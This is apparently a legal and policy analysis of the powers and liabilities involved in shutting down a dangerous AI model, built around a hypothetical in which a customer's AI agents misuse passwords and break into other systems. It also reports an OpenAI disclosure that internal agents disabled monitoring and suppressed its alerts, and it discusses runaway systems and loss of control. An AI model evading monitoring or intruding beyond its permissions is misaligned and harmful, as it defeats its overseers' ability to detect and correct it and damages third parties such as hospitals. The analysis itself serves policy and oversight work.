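The complaint asks for abatement (an order to end the nuisance), an injunction and civil penalties. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants the judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. Neither news report mentions a request to take ChatGPT or any particular model offline. The allegations are mostly about research. According to the complaint, OpenAI puts safeguards on its public models but deliberately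 omits or removes them during training and experiments. An injunction based on those allegations might stop OpenAI from testing models without safeguards until it had a secure environment, which would restrict internal deployment but leave the public service running.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit singled out the company over a challenge every major AI developer had identified, and that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards since July. The stronger safeguards could help OpenAI in court, because a judge will usually refuse an injunction against conduct that is unlikely to happen again. The state can respond by citing OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts.

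Public nuisance law is flexible enough to cover a new kind of danger, but judges disagree about how far it extends. California courts held paint companies responsible for promoting lead paint decades earlier, while Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused in 2021 to treat opioid marketing as a public nuisance. The lead paint case took 19 years, ending in a $305 million settlement in 2019.

California has not treated its case against OpenAI as an emergency. Bonta served a subpoena in September and sued four months after the attack. His office says OpenAI still has not answered detailed questions about other incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). Even if he wins an order for better safeguards, OpenAI might be able to delay it by appealing, because in California an appeal normally suspends an injunction that requires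 a party to act, though not one that forbids it from acting.

Florida has asked for faster and more explicit limits. Its Attorney General, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman in June, mainly over ChatGPT's alleged harm to its users, especially children. On 28 September, he requested a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The proposed order would leave ChatGPT available to adults. The motion cites OpenAI's own safety warnings as evidence. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training its most capable models (Downing, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*). That may make an injunction seem less urgent, although OpenAI could end a voluntary pause at any time.

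### Orders to data centres and network carriers

If the developer ignores an injunction, the plaintiff can turn to the companies that keep the model running, because a federal injunction also binds anyone who knows about it and actively helps the defendant break it. In 2015, a federal judge in New York applied this rule to Cloudflare, which was helping to deliver a music website that a court had ordered to stop operating. Cloudflare argued that its service was automatic and that the site could stay online without it, but the judge held that Cloudflare had to stop serving the site. A court could treat a data-centre operator the same way if it kept hosting a model that had been ordered offline.

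Federal judges can also use the All Writs Act to issue orders to outside companies. In 1977, the Supreme Court relied on it to uphold an order making a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. The Court required that the company be closely enough connected to the case and that the help not be unreasonably burdensome. Disconnecting one tenant's servers would probably meet those requirements more easily than shutting down a building full of other companies' machines.

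Judges have issued emergency orders of this kind against botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. In 2010, Microsoft obtained a temporary order that made Verisign, which manages internet addresses ending in ".com", disable 277 addresses used by the Waledac botnet. Nobody had accused Verisign of wrongdoing. The following year, another court let the Justice Department send a stop command to American computers infected by the Coreflood botnet. Unlike the people behind these botnets, a frontier developer would have a lawful business to protect, so it would put up a much stronger defence.

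The operator is usually a better target for an order than the network carriers, because one company controls the machines. To isolate a data centre, a court might have to order several internet carriers, and the exchanges where their networks meet, to disconnect it. Colgan and colleagues consider the legal powers to force a disconnection "ill-suited, untested, or both". One of those powers is the president's authority to close wire communications in wartime.

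The court also has to know where to send the order. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run one are smaller, less visible and more numerous, as Colgan and colleagues point out. A judge could order the developer to list its sites, but a developer already defying one order might delay answering another. A site's operator, like a cloud company, might also need the developer's help to find the right machines.

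### Why officials cannot simply cut the power

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the electricity to a runaway AI system fast enough. They consider a system that runs on hardware officials can identify and is only moderately dangerous, because officials facing a threat to civilisation might disregard the legal obstacles. They call the power grid "at best a weak backstop" to the courts.

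Cutting off a model's power is difficult partly because many organisations share control of the electricity supply. Federal regulators oversee interstate transmission and wholesale sales, while states oversee local distribution and most sales to customers, including data centres. Regional grid operators balance supply and demand. The largest, PJM, covers 67 million people between Washington and Chicago. Slashdot reports that PJM said it had no authority to curtail data centres' power and would need the cooperation of individual states. Utilities can disconnect customers for unpaid bills or dangerous wiring, but their usual rules do not obviously cover a customer whose software is attacking other people's computers.

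A governor might have more power than a utility. California's emergency law lists cyberterrorism among the possible causes of a state of emergency, during which the governor can commandeer private property and pay for it later. A governor could argue that this allows the state to take over a data centre and switch it off. This use of the law would be new, and a developer would surely challenge it.

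### Federal emergency orders

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary issue emergency orders during a war, a power shortage or an emergency with "other causes". The phrase "other causes" could arguably cover an AI attack on the grid. But the secretary can order companies only to connect facilities or to generate, deliver, exchange or transmit electricity, and permission to disconnect a customer would be an odd reading of that list.

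The Energy Department has nevertheless stretched section 202(c) before. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how the department used it in May 2025 to stop a Michigan utility from closing an old coal plant that neither the utility nor grid operators thought they needed. The paper calls the order unprecedented in several ways. S&P Global reports that a year later, appeals court judges in Washington questioned whether the government could override state plans when no emergency was imminent. Even a ruling for the government would not settle whether it could order a disconnection.

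In 2026, the department used the same section to let grid operators switch data centres to their own backup generators. Gibson Dunn's *DOE’s Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers’ Backup Power* (2026) describes a May order that let PJM do this as a last resort when rolling blackouts were possible. In July, PJM warned data centres to be ready to switch within 15 minutes but did not require them to switch, according to Spotlight PA (2026). These orders save grid electricity for other customers while the data centres and any AI models in them keep running.

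Section 215A of the same act is a better fit for an AI attack. If the president declares a grid security emergency, the energy secretary can order measures to protect important parts of the electricity system. The grounds for declaring one include a malicious electronic attack, or the imminent danger of one, that could seriously disrupt the grid. If AI agents were attacking power companies, the secretary could argue that disconnecting the agents' data centre would protect the grid. The developer might reply that an AI agent cannot act maliciously. Section 215A would not help if the agents were attacking only hospitals or banks, and no president appears to have used it.

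### Texas and backup power

Texas Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, requires utilities to be able to cut power to large new users, generally those needing at least 75 megawatts, when the grid is so short of electricity that it has to disconnect customers. The requirement covers users that connect after 2025 and exempts some critical facilities. pv magazine calls this kind of law a "kill switch". An AI danger would not trigger the Texas law unless it also caused a severe power shortage.

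Such laws may make data centres less dependent on the grid. James Roth of Bloom Energy, which sells on-site power equipment and so has an interest in the matter, told the magazine's sister site that the risk of sudden cuts was "simply unsustainable" for operators that had promised customers continuous service. Many data centres already have generators, and in two recent cases cited by Colgan and colleagues, backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Officials would therefore probably need the operator's help to shut down a data centre by cutting its power, and an operator willing to help could switch off the servers itself.

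Some developers also generate much of their own electricity, which gives courts another way to stop a model. The civil-rights group NAACP asked a federal court for a preliminary injunction over the temporary gas turbines that power xAI's data centres from Southaven, Mississippi. xAI replied that if it suddenly lost that power, its chatbot Grok would "largely cease to function", according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sounds Alarm Over Power Shutdown* (2026). xAI had good reason to exaggerate, but if it was right, a judge could take Grok offline in a dispute about pollution without deciding whether the model was dangerous.

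## Who bears the cost when a widely used model is switched off?

The developer and its customers bear most of the cost. A developer that loses revenue because of a shutdown order will rarely recover it from the government, and its standard contracts give customers little or nothing for their losses. Those contracts do not bind outsiders, so a non-customer hospital harmed by a dangerous model while the developer delayed shutting it down could sue for much larger sums.

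### What a business customer can claim

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* let the company suspend a business customer that breaks its rules or that the law prohibits it from serving. It can also suspend service because of a risk to its services or because one of its own suppliers cuts it off. Anthropic promises reasonable efforts to restore access but accepts no liability for losses from a suspension. If a cloud provider suspended Anthropic, Anthropic's customers would therefore bear their own losses.

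An American business that lost Fable 5 in June could have argued that none of these grounds applied to it, because Lutnick's letter did not prohibit Anthropic from serving Americans. Anthropic would have had two good answers. It may suspend service if it reasonably believes the law prohibits it, and many American businesses employ foreigners. It may also suspend a customer if serving that customer would become materially more expensive, and checking every user's nationality probably would have made it so.

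A May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement lets the company suspend customers when the law requires it, when they break the rules, or when there is a "Security Emergency", which it defines as dangerous use by that customer or its users. An older version, OpenAI's *Business Terms*, was broader and covered any credible risk of harm to a third party.

A voluntary shutdown for everyone fits both companies' wording less well. In the Friday-evening example, the developer could clearly suspend the customer whose agents are misusing passwords, but its other customers have done nothing wrong and no law requires it to cut them off. It would probably argue that it was withdrawing one model rather than suspending the service. OpenAI's agreement lets it change its services, and Anthropic does not promise uninterrupted service.

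Cloud contracts often give customers a discount, called a service credit, for time when the service is down. Neither developer's general terms provide this discount. OpenAI's *Service credit terms* (2026) use "service credits" in a different sense, which includes money that customers have paid in advance.

Both developers' terms also include a force majeure clause, which excuses a company for failing to perform because of events beyond its reasonable control. OpenAI's 2025 clause lists government action as an example. The clause does not excuse late payment, and ConductAtlas' *Force majeure exclusion for payment obligations* (2026) shows the same exception in OpenAI's January 2026 terms. A customer that has promised to spend a minimum amount may therefore have to keep paying during a shutdown. If OpenAI materially reduces its service, a customer has five business days to decide to leave and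 must then give 30 days' notice, so an 18-day outage would end before the customer could leave. Under the 2025 text, a customer that left might also owe the rest of its minimum commitment immediately.

Suppose a business pays a fixed $60,000 a month under Anthropic's terms, and the model it relies on is unavailable for 18 days of a 30-day month. It switches to an older model, loses $100,000 in profit because the results are worse, and spends $40,000 on engineers to adapt its software. Its losses total $140,000, and if the suspension clause applies, it recovers nothing.

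If the business persuaded an arbitrator that the clause did not apply, it still could not claim lost profits or the cost of a substitute. It might recover the fees for the 18 days, which come to $36,000, or about a quarter of its loss. Anthropic also caps damages at the previous 12 months' fees, but here the cap would be $720,000 and would not reduce the amount recovered.

Customers who pay by use would at least stop paying for a model once it was switched off. According to Rambler's *Пользователи оказались недовольны возвращением ИИ Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 cost twice as much to use as Anthropic's older Opus 4.8, so a customer that moved the same work to Opus would have paid half as much but received weaker answers.

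Few customers would find a claim worth pursuing. They must spend 45 days trying to settle with Anthropic, or 60 with OpenAI, before starting arbitration, and neither company allows class actions. OpenAI's liability cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, but a careful safety shutdown is unlikely to be either. The largest customers may have negotiated better terms.

### What customers lost in June 2026

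Anthropic had included Fable 5 in its subscriptions only until 23 June, so many people paid for an upgrade as soon as it came out. After the shutdown, Anthropic offered them partial refunds. VTC News' *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic* reports that only people who had bought or upgraded a plan between 9 and 14 June qualified. Some American users complained that they had cancelled in time and received nothing. Users in the EU had more success getting refunds because European consumer law generally lets people cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason.

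To get a refund, subscribers had to cancel by the end of 20 June, and those who had paid through Apple had to request it from Apple, according to 新智元's *Fable 5被禁，Anthropic开始退钱了* (2026). Some who had paid $220 reported getting only half back.

When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic included it in paid plans for another week, but only for up to half of a subscriber's weekly usage limit. Users complained that they had been promised two weeks and were getting about ten days. Anthropic then extended the offer to 12 July, as Android Authority's *Claude Fable 5 promotion extended after backlash over early cutoff* (2026) reported. Subscribers therefore got roughly 15 days, including the three before the shutdown, though most of those days had the lower limit.

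Fable 5 was also more cautious when it came back. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* quotes a testing group, BridgeMind, whose debugging score for the model fell from 86.2 to 25.9 because the new safeguards kept passing tasks to Opus 4.8. Nobody has independently verified that result.

There is no public figure for what businesses lost. The law firm Steptoe advised them not to rely on a single model for anything critical, and noted that global firms might have to use citizenship to decide which staff could use which tools. Keeping a second model ready costs money even if no shutdown occurs, and developers' terms do not cover that cost either.

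### Can the developer make a government pay?

The US government cannot be sued unless Congress has allowed it. A successful case under the Administrative Procedure Act brings no damages. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows damages for some wrongs by federal employees, but excludes decisions that involve an official's discretion, even if the official abused it. Deciding that a model is too dangerous to leave online would almost certainly count as discretionary. A developer could therefore win a ruling that an order was unlawful and still receive no compensation for lost revenue.

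The developer's best claim for compensation is under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. A company can bring such a claim in the Court of Federal Claims. Courts treat trade secrets as property, so a model's weights would probably qualify, but the developer would find it much harder to show that an order to stop using them was a taking.

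Two wartime cases suggest that a developer's right to compensation may depend on whether the government takes possession of the model or only orders it offline. In 1942, the government ordered gold mines to close so that their workers would move to mines producing metals the military needed. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) that the owners were not entitled to compensation, because the government had never taken possession of the mines. In 1943, the government seized a coal mine to prevent a strike and ran it for several months. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the Court made the government pay the owner. An order to take a model offline looks like the gold mine case. If officials seized the weights or ran the model themselves, the developer would have a much better claim to compensation.

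The danger that prompts an order also weakens the developer's claim for compensation. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court held that Kansas owed nothing to a brewer when it banned his business, because forbidding a harmful use of property does not take the property. Modern courts often weigh the economic damage, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. Under that test, a developer whose agents were breaking into hospital computer systems would have a weak claim. The claim would be stronger if the model turned out to be harmless, particularly after a long shutdown, but courts have allowed temporary restrictions lasting years without compensation.

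Export controls raise a further difficulty for compensation claims. In *Mitchell Arms v. United States* (1993), a federal appeals court held that a gun importer that lost its permits to import rifles had no property right in being able to sell them. Anthropic could distinguish that case because it had not needed a licence when it released Fable 5. But if it also argued that Commerce had no authority to require a licence, the government could reply that an unauthorised act is not a taking. *Darby Development v. United States* (2024) weakened that reply, because the same court let landlords claim compensation for an eviction ban that exceeded an agency's powers.

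Customers would find it even harder to get compensation from the government. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government requisitioned a steel company's output and left a buyer without the steel it had contracted for. The Supreme Court held that the buyer had no claim against the government, although its contract had become worthless.

Section 706 of the Communications Act, which lets the president close communications facilities in wartime, has a compensation clause. The president decides what amount is fair, and an owner who disagrees gets 75% of it and can sue for the rest. However, the clause covers the government's "use or control" of a facility, and the statute lists closing a facility separately. The owner of a data centre that had to disconnect its cables might therefore get nothing, while the owner of one that the government took over would be paid.

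States have similar protection. California's emergency law, for example, shields the state from claims over discretionary decisions made under it.

Article 340 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows claims for damage caused by EU institutions. The company must show that the institution broke a rule meant to protect the company, that the breach was sufficiently serious, and that the breach directly caused the loss. An honest mistake about a difficult technical question will rarely be serious enough, because the Commission must have "manifestly and gravely" exceeded the limits of its discretion.

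Even a serious breach by a regulator may bring little compensation. In 2001, the European Commission blocked a merger between two French electrical companies, Schneider and Legrand. A court annulled the decision because the Commission had not properly told Schneider of one objection. Schneider, which had by then sold Legrand, claimed about €1.66 billion. In 2009, the Court of Justice accepted that the breach was serious but found that Schneider's own decision to go through with the sale had caused most of the loss. It allowed compensation only for Schneider's costs in the Commission's reopened review.

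An AI developer could face the same objection. If the Commission banned a model in the EU and the developer withdrew it worldwide, the developer would struggle to recover the losses it suffered outside Europe.

### Protection for companies that obey

A company that follows a government order usually has a good defence if its customers sue. California's Civil Code excuses a party when the law prevents it from performing a contract. Section 707 of the Defense Production Act goes further, protecting a company from damages and penalties that result "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order under the act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. IEEPA has a similar clause for people who comply in good faith. The export-control statute behind the June order appears to have no protection as broad.

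Section 707 does not cover the company's own losses. Chemical companies that had made the herbicide Agent Orange under DPA orders settled claims by Vietnam veterans and then asked the government to reimburse them. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court ruled against them because the section gives companies a defence when others sue them but no right to repayment.

It is less clear whether the protection covers an informal request. During the Vietnam War, McDonnell Douglas delivered airliners late because officials had pressed manufacturers, often without formal paperwork, to put military orders first. A federal appeals court held in 1976 that this pressure could excuse the delay, since formal DPA orders could have followed. That ruling would be harder to apply to a telephone call like the one Anthropic received in June, because the officials were not trying to obtain defence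 supplies.

A developer that stops a model entirely on its own initiative has none of this protection and must rely on its contracts, so it has a reason to ask worried officials to put their demand in writing and name the law that authorizes it.

### Liability for leaving a dangerous model online

The liability limits in a developer's contracts do not protect it against people who never signed them. A patient injured because AI agents disabled a hospital's equipment could sue the developer for negligence. The patient would have to show that a reasonable company would have stopped the model, and that stopping it would have prevented the injury. In the Friday-evening example, the customer's warning at 6 p.m. would be important evidence, because the developer could no longer claim ignorance.

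California also recognises a claim against manufacturers that learn of a defect after selling a product and unreasonably fail to recall it. Many other states are more reluctant to require recalls. Courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product, but in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product-liability case over the chatbot Character.AI go ahead.

A company that knows about a danger and ignores it can owe much larger damages. California allows punitive damages for conscious disregard of other people's safety. In 1981, one of its appeals courts upheld $3.5 million in such damages against Ford over the Pinto. Ford had known from crash tests that the car's fuel tank was vulnerable. A developer's monitoring records could similarly be used as evidence that it knew its model was dangerous.

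Compensation for purely financial harm is harder to recover. In 2019, California's Supreme Court held that businesses near a gas leak could not sue in negligence for lost income when they had suffered no injury or property damage. Many victims of an AI break-in might also have only financial losses, so a developer's liability could be much smaller than the harm its model caused.

A new directive will make EU law stricter by holding manufacturers liable for defective software, including AI, that goes on the market after 9 December 2026. The liability covers injury, property damage and the loss of personal data, and contracts cannot exclude it. But only individuals can claim under the directive, so a hospital would have to rely on other law.

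### What directors owe shareholders

Shareholders might sue directors for shutting down a profitable model, but they would probably lose. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts rarely second-guess directors who informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no personal stake in the decision. Directors do not have to be certain that a model is dangerous before shutting it down.

Ignoring the danger could expose directors to more serious claims. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, shareholders accused the company's directors of failing to oversee safety. In 2021, a Delaware judge let the case proceed, partly because the board had allegedly treated the first crash as a public-relations problem and not considered grounding the aircraft. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. Shareholders in such cases must show bad faith, so a board that examined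 the logs on Friday evening and made an honest mistake would be fairly safe, unlike one that had set up no way to hear about the logs.

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires their directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public mission and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. This makes a costly shutdown easier to defend, and OpenAI's directors have even more freedom because of the company's agreement with California. However, only shareholders, not the other people affected, can sue to enforce this balance, and they generally need to own at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth if the company is listed.

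### Do these rules favour waiting or acting?

The liability rules favour switching a model off when its developer has clear evidence of danger. The developer's customers can recover little, its directors have strong protection, and the claims it would face for waiting have no contractual limit. An official order would make a shutdown legally safer still, but waiting for one would be a mistake if people might be hurt in the meantime, because the lack of an order is a weak defence to negligence.

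The rules give a developer less reason to switch off a model when the evidence is ambiguous or the likely harm is financial. The developer is certain to lose revenue from a shutdown, while a lawsuit over harm to outsiders may never come or may fail. A developer could also try to protect itself by not looking closely for problems, though the Boeing case makes that risky for its directors.

Officials have little legal reason to prefer ordering a shutdown to not ordering one. The government rarely has to pay for a mistaken shutdown, and the same immunity for discretionary decisions usually protects it when it fails to order one.

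## Where do these powers leave gaps or collide?

In the Friday-evening example, several companies could stop the misbehaving agents within an hour, but nobody outside the developer could count on stopping the whole model before the following week. The existing powers work best on a model that a company sells over the internet from its own country, and less well on one that has never left the company, has open weights, or runs on somebody else's servers. Some powers also conflict.

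### From Friday evening to Tuesday

The customer can act first because the agents causing the trouble are its own. It can revoke their access without asking anyone and at almost no legal risk. If the customer hesitates, its cloud provider or the developer can suspend its account. The agents should be offline by about 7 p.m.

That is enough if the customer set up its agents badly, which is close to what the developer's engineers believe. If the fault lies in the model, other customers' agents may soon do the same. Nobody knows on Friday evening which explanation is right. The companies' contracts let them act despite the doubt, but a judge or a regulator would want evidence that the model itself was dangerous.

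| When | Who could act | On what | Legal risk of acting | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | The customer, the developer or a cloud provider | One customer's agents | Very low | The model for everyone else |
| Friday night | The developer's chief executive or board | The whole model | Low | Possibly a partner's licensed copy |
| Friday night | The three clouds | The model in their own catalogues | Fairly low, but private contracts may differ | The developer's own API |
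| Friday night | The company hosting the API | The developer's account | Depends on a contract the public has not seen | Copies on other clouds |
| Saturday | The Commerce Department, by export-control letter | Foreign users | Considerable, though a court might never rule | Service to Americans, if the developer can identify them |
| The weekend | A federal judge, if a victim sues | Probably one customer's agents | The victim may have to post security | Nearly everything |
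| Tuesday | A California judge, if the attorney general sues | The whole service | The state could lose on disputed evidence | Everything, until the judge rules |
| Days to two weeks | The European Commission, by urgent ban | The EU market | A court could find the power invalid | The service outside the EU |

Officials who wanted the whole model offline that night would do best to call the developer and the three cloud providers. None of them would be legally required to comply, though AWS's terms allow it to act on such a request. A letter on Saturday would be quick, since officials in June spent about a day on calls before sending their letter.

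The customer's agents will probably stop on Friday evening, while the developer keeps the model running all weekend. That decision would be defensible given the evidence. It would be much harder to defend if a second customer reported the same behaviour on Saturday and the developer still did nothing.

### The following weeks

Further intrusions would make every outside power easier to use. In the second week, a federal judge could extend a temporary order, and a California judge who had granted one would hold a fuller hearing. By then the Commission could have imposed an urgent ban, and the developer could be asking the General Court in Luxembourg to suspend it.

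After a month, the developer might have lost in a trial court but persuaded an appeals court, as Napster did, to let the model run during the appeal. An ordinary EU withdrawal would still be months away. The two sides would probably settle before a final ruling, because the developer would be losing customers and the government would be defending a doubtful order. Even if American and European orders both held, people in other countries might still have access, and the developer's staff could keep using the model unless an order covered internal use.

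### If the model is only in use inside the company

If the agents belong to the developer's own researchers and the model has never been on sale, there is no customer to suspend and no catalogue to remove the model from. Outsiders might learn of the problem only when a victim notices the intrusion.

The chief executive, the board and a cloud company that hosts the research can still stop the model. The Commission could not withdraw the model from the market, because it would not be on the market. An export-control letter would have a stronger legal basis than it did in June because it would mainly affect foreign employees who handle the weights, but their American colleagues could continue working.

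The AI Kill Switch Act might not cover internal models either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reads it as covering only systems that a company offers to others. A rival bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), deals with internal models more clearly. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model trained with more than 10^26 calculations.

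The Secretary would first have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a listed kind of behaviour, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. If time is short, the Secretary could issue a provisional order of up to 45 days on a preliminary determination, without warning the developer. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding.

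*Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the bill's reporting duties are much broader than the Secretary's power to issue orders. A developer would have to report losing control of a model even if nobody was harmed, but the Secretary could issue an order only if a disaster was foreseeable. In the internal version of the example, agents moving through an ordinary company's network would probably not meet that standard, but agents inside a hospital's or power company's systems might.

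### If anyone can download the weights

The developer of an open-weight model can switch off its own hosted version, websites can stop distributing the weights, and cloud companies can suspend customers who misuse their copies. If someone runs a copy on a private computer, the authorities would have to find that person and act against them.

An order under the FRONTIER Act would apply to modified versions of the named model, and to later models trained largely on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew of the order and acted "in concert" with them. It probably wouldn't bind someone who downloaded the weights before the order and has had no contact with the developer, so it would cover many copies that it could not stop people from running.

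The bill would be more useful before a release. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to copy, so the Secretary could block publication of the weights if the risk was already clear. After publication, an order could at most slow their spread.

### If a customer or a government agency has its own copy

A bank that runs a licensed copy of a model on its own servers can keep it running after the developer has withdrawn the model everywhere else. The developer could end the licence if the bank had broken it, but would need a court to enforce the termination. The company that houses the servers might be able to shut them down sooner, if its contract with the bank allowed it.

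Neither federal bill deals well with this case. The AI Kill Switch Act applies to companies that offer a system to others, so it would not cover a bank that uses a model for its own work. A FRONTIER order is addressed to a developer, and the bank could argue that it was acting alone. If a partner such as Microsoft had trained a large enough model of its own, the Secretary could send it a separate order.

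If a federal agency has the copy, the president can order the agency to stop using it. This is probably the clearest shutdown power anyone in the United States has, and nearly the only one that would work in this case. States cannot regulate federal operations, and the EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The FRONTIER Act excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from the risks that could justify an order. The developer could not easily stop the agency by ending its licence either, because under 28 U.S.C. 1498 a copyright owner can claim money from the US government for unauthorised use but cannot get an injunction.

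### If the servers are abroad

An American judge can order an American developer to switch off servers in another country, such as Ireland, because the people who control them are in the United States. The EU's powers over models depend on whether the developer sells in the EU, wherever the servers are. Location matters much more when a foreign company runs the servers and the developer cannot or will not stop them, because whoever wants them shut down would then have to ask the government of the country where they are.

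British ministers could try using the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which allows emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. The regulations can prohibit specified activities and let officials confiscate or destroy property. These powers are probably broad enough to switch off a data centre. The regulations expire after 30 days, or after seven if Parliament does not approve them. Ministers would also have to show that existing laws were inadequate and that the measure was proportionate, which would be difficult while experts disagreed. No British law deals specifically with shutting down AI. The Labour MP Alex Sobel told the House of Commons in June that there was "no big red button" for a dangerous data centre, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026).

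Alex Sobel wanted to create a shutdown power by amending the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), which would update the security rules for essential services. ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment* contains the text, which would let a minister direct the shutdown of data centres or the AI systems in them. The government rejected a similar amendment from the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* reports the government's reasoning that blocking a model in Britain would not stop people building or misusing it elsewhere.

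The government's own changes to the bill are narrower. *What the Cyber Security & Resilience Bill means for organisations today* (NCC Group, 2026) says that ministers could make an essential service remove a risky supplier's product. An energy company might therefore have to give up a model that the rest of Britain kept using. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a further clause, from October, that would let the government inspect AI developers worldwide, test their systems and penalise those that refuse. *Cyber security* (Miller) describes the bill's AI clause more modestly, as a way to gather information after someone loses control of an agent. Neither Smith nor Miller mentions a power to shut a model down. In September, NCC Group expected the bill to become law in early 2027.

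Chinese authorities have more direct powers over AI services offered to the public. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, regulators can order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. The Cyberspace Administration of China can also have other organisations block a service from abroad. The Cybersecurity Law allows officials, with the State Council's approval, to restrict communications in a particular region during a major security incident. But the 2023 measures do not apply to a model that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in mainland China. They would make little difference in the Friday-evening example, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic officially offers its service there. They would matter for a developer such as DeepSeek, though an order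 from Beijing would not remove its open weights from computers in other countries.

### Orders to stop and orders to supply

A lawful order to stop usually protects a developer from its customers' claims, but not from another part of the government that orders it to keep supplying the model. US agencies already disagree about AI developers. The Atlantic Council notes that the Commerce Department kept a testing agreement with Anthropic while the Pentagon was calling the company a supply-chain risk.

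A developer could probably comply with both an export-control letter and a Defense Production Act order to supply the Pentagon by serving only the Pentagon's American staff. If Homeland Security had the power to order a complete shutdown and used it, the developer could not obey both departments. The president could resolve the conflict by withdrawing one order, but until then the developer would be breaking the law whatever it did. A federal supply order would probably override a state shutdown order, because federal law prevails when a company cannot comply with both.

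The two federal bills could also conflict. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. No other law would authorise such a restriction unless it expressly mentioned the FRONTIER Act's procedure, and the AI Kill Switch Act does not. If Congress passed both bills as written, a developer could argue that a Homeland Security order under the AI Kill Switch Act was unenforceable. The government would reply that its order responded to an incident that had already happened rather than an imminent risk. Congress could avoid the dispute by adding a sentence to either bill.

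Officials could also avoid that exclusivity rule, because it applies only when catastrophic risk is a substantial part of their reason for acting. A future secretary could cite the risk from foreign military intelligence, as Lutnick did in June, and argue that export controls were still available.

### Could California still order a shutdown?

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the kind of state law this provision targets.

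Emergency shutdowns are not on the list, so California could argue that the bill leaves its proposed shutdown power intact, although the bill would probably override the independent tests of the switch and the 48-hour reporting deadline. A developer would answer that Congress had created a complete federal system for emergencies and left no room for a state one. California's reading seems better, because the bill's exclusivity rule mentions only federal officials. The bill also preserves state laws that apply to everyone, so the state's nuisance suit against OpenAI could probably continue.

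Trahan has since changed her position. Broadband Breakfast reports that on 19 November she published an outline of a new version that would override weaker state laws and keep more protective ones, "to create a federal floor". The text had not appeared a week later. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

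The original approach had critics in both parties. Bullock, the LawAI researcher who doubted the June letter's legality, called an earlier draft by the same sponsors the best federal proposal yet, but thought it harmful on balance because it overrode so many state laws (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026). Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). Developers would like a single set of rules, and Lieu has tried to win them over by asking whether they would prefer one federal law or 50 state ones. But he has said he would reject a bill that stopped states from going further.

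Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, which makes Congress more likely to pass minimum federal standards, though President Trump could veto them. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain. If federal standards became law, a developer might have to meet federal and California requirements separately before it could bring a model back online.

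### When Washington and Brussels disagree

The June order removed Fable 5 from Europe without giving any European government a say. Britain had even reviewed the model before its release, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis, which concluded that allies who depend on American models have no "meaningful recourse". EU law offers little help. The AI Act lets the Commission restrict a model but not make a company supply one. The EU's blocking statute forbids European companies to comply with listed foreign laws, but the list covers US sanctions on countries such as Cuba and Iran, not US export controls. Even if the Commission added export controls to the list, it would still need Anthropic to run the model.

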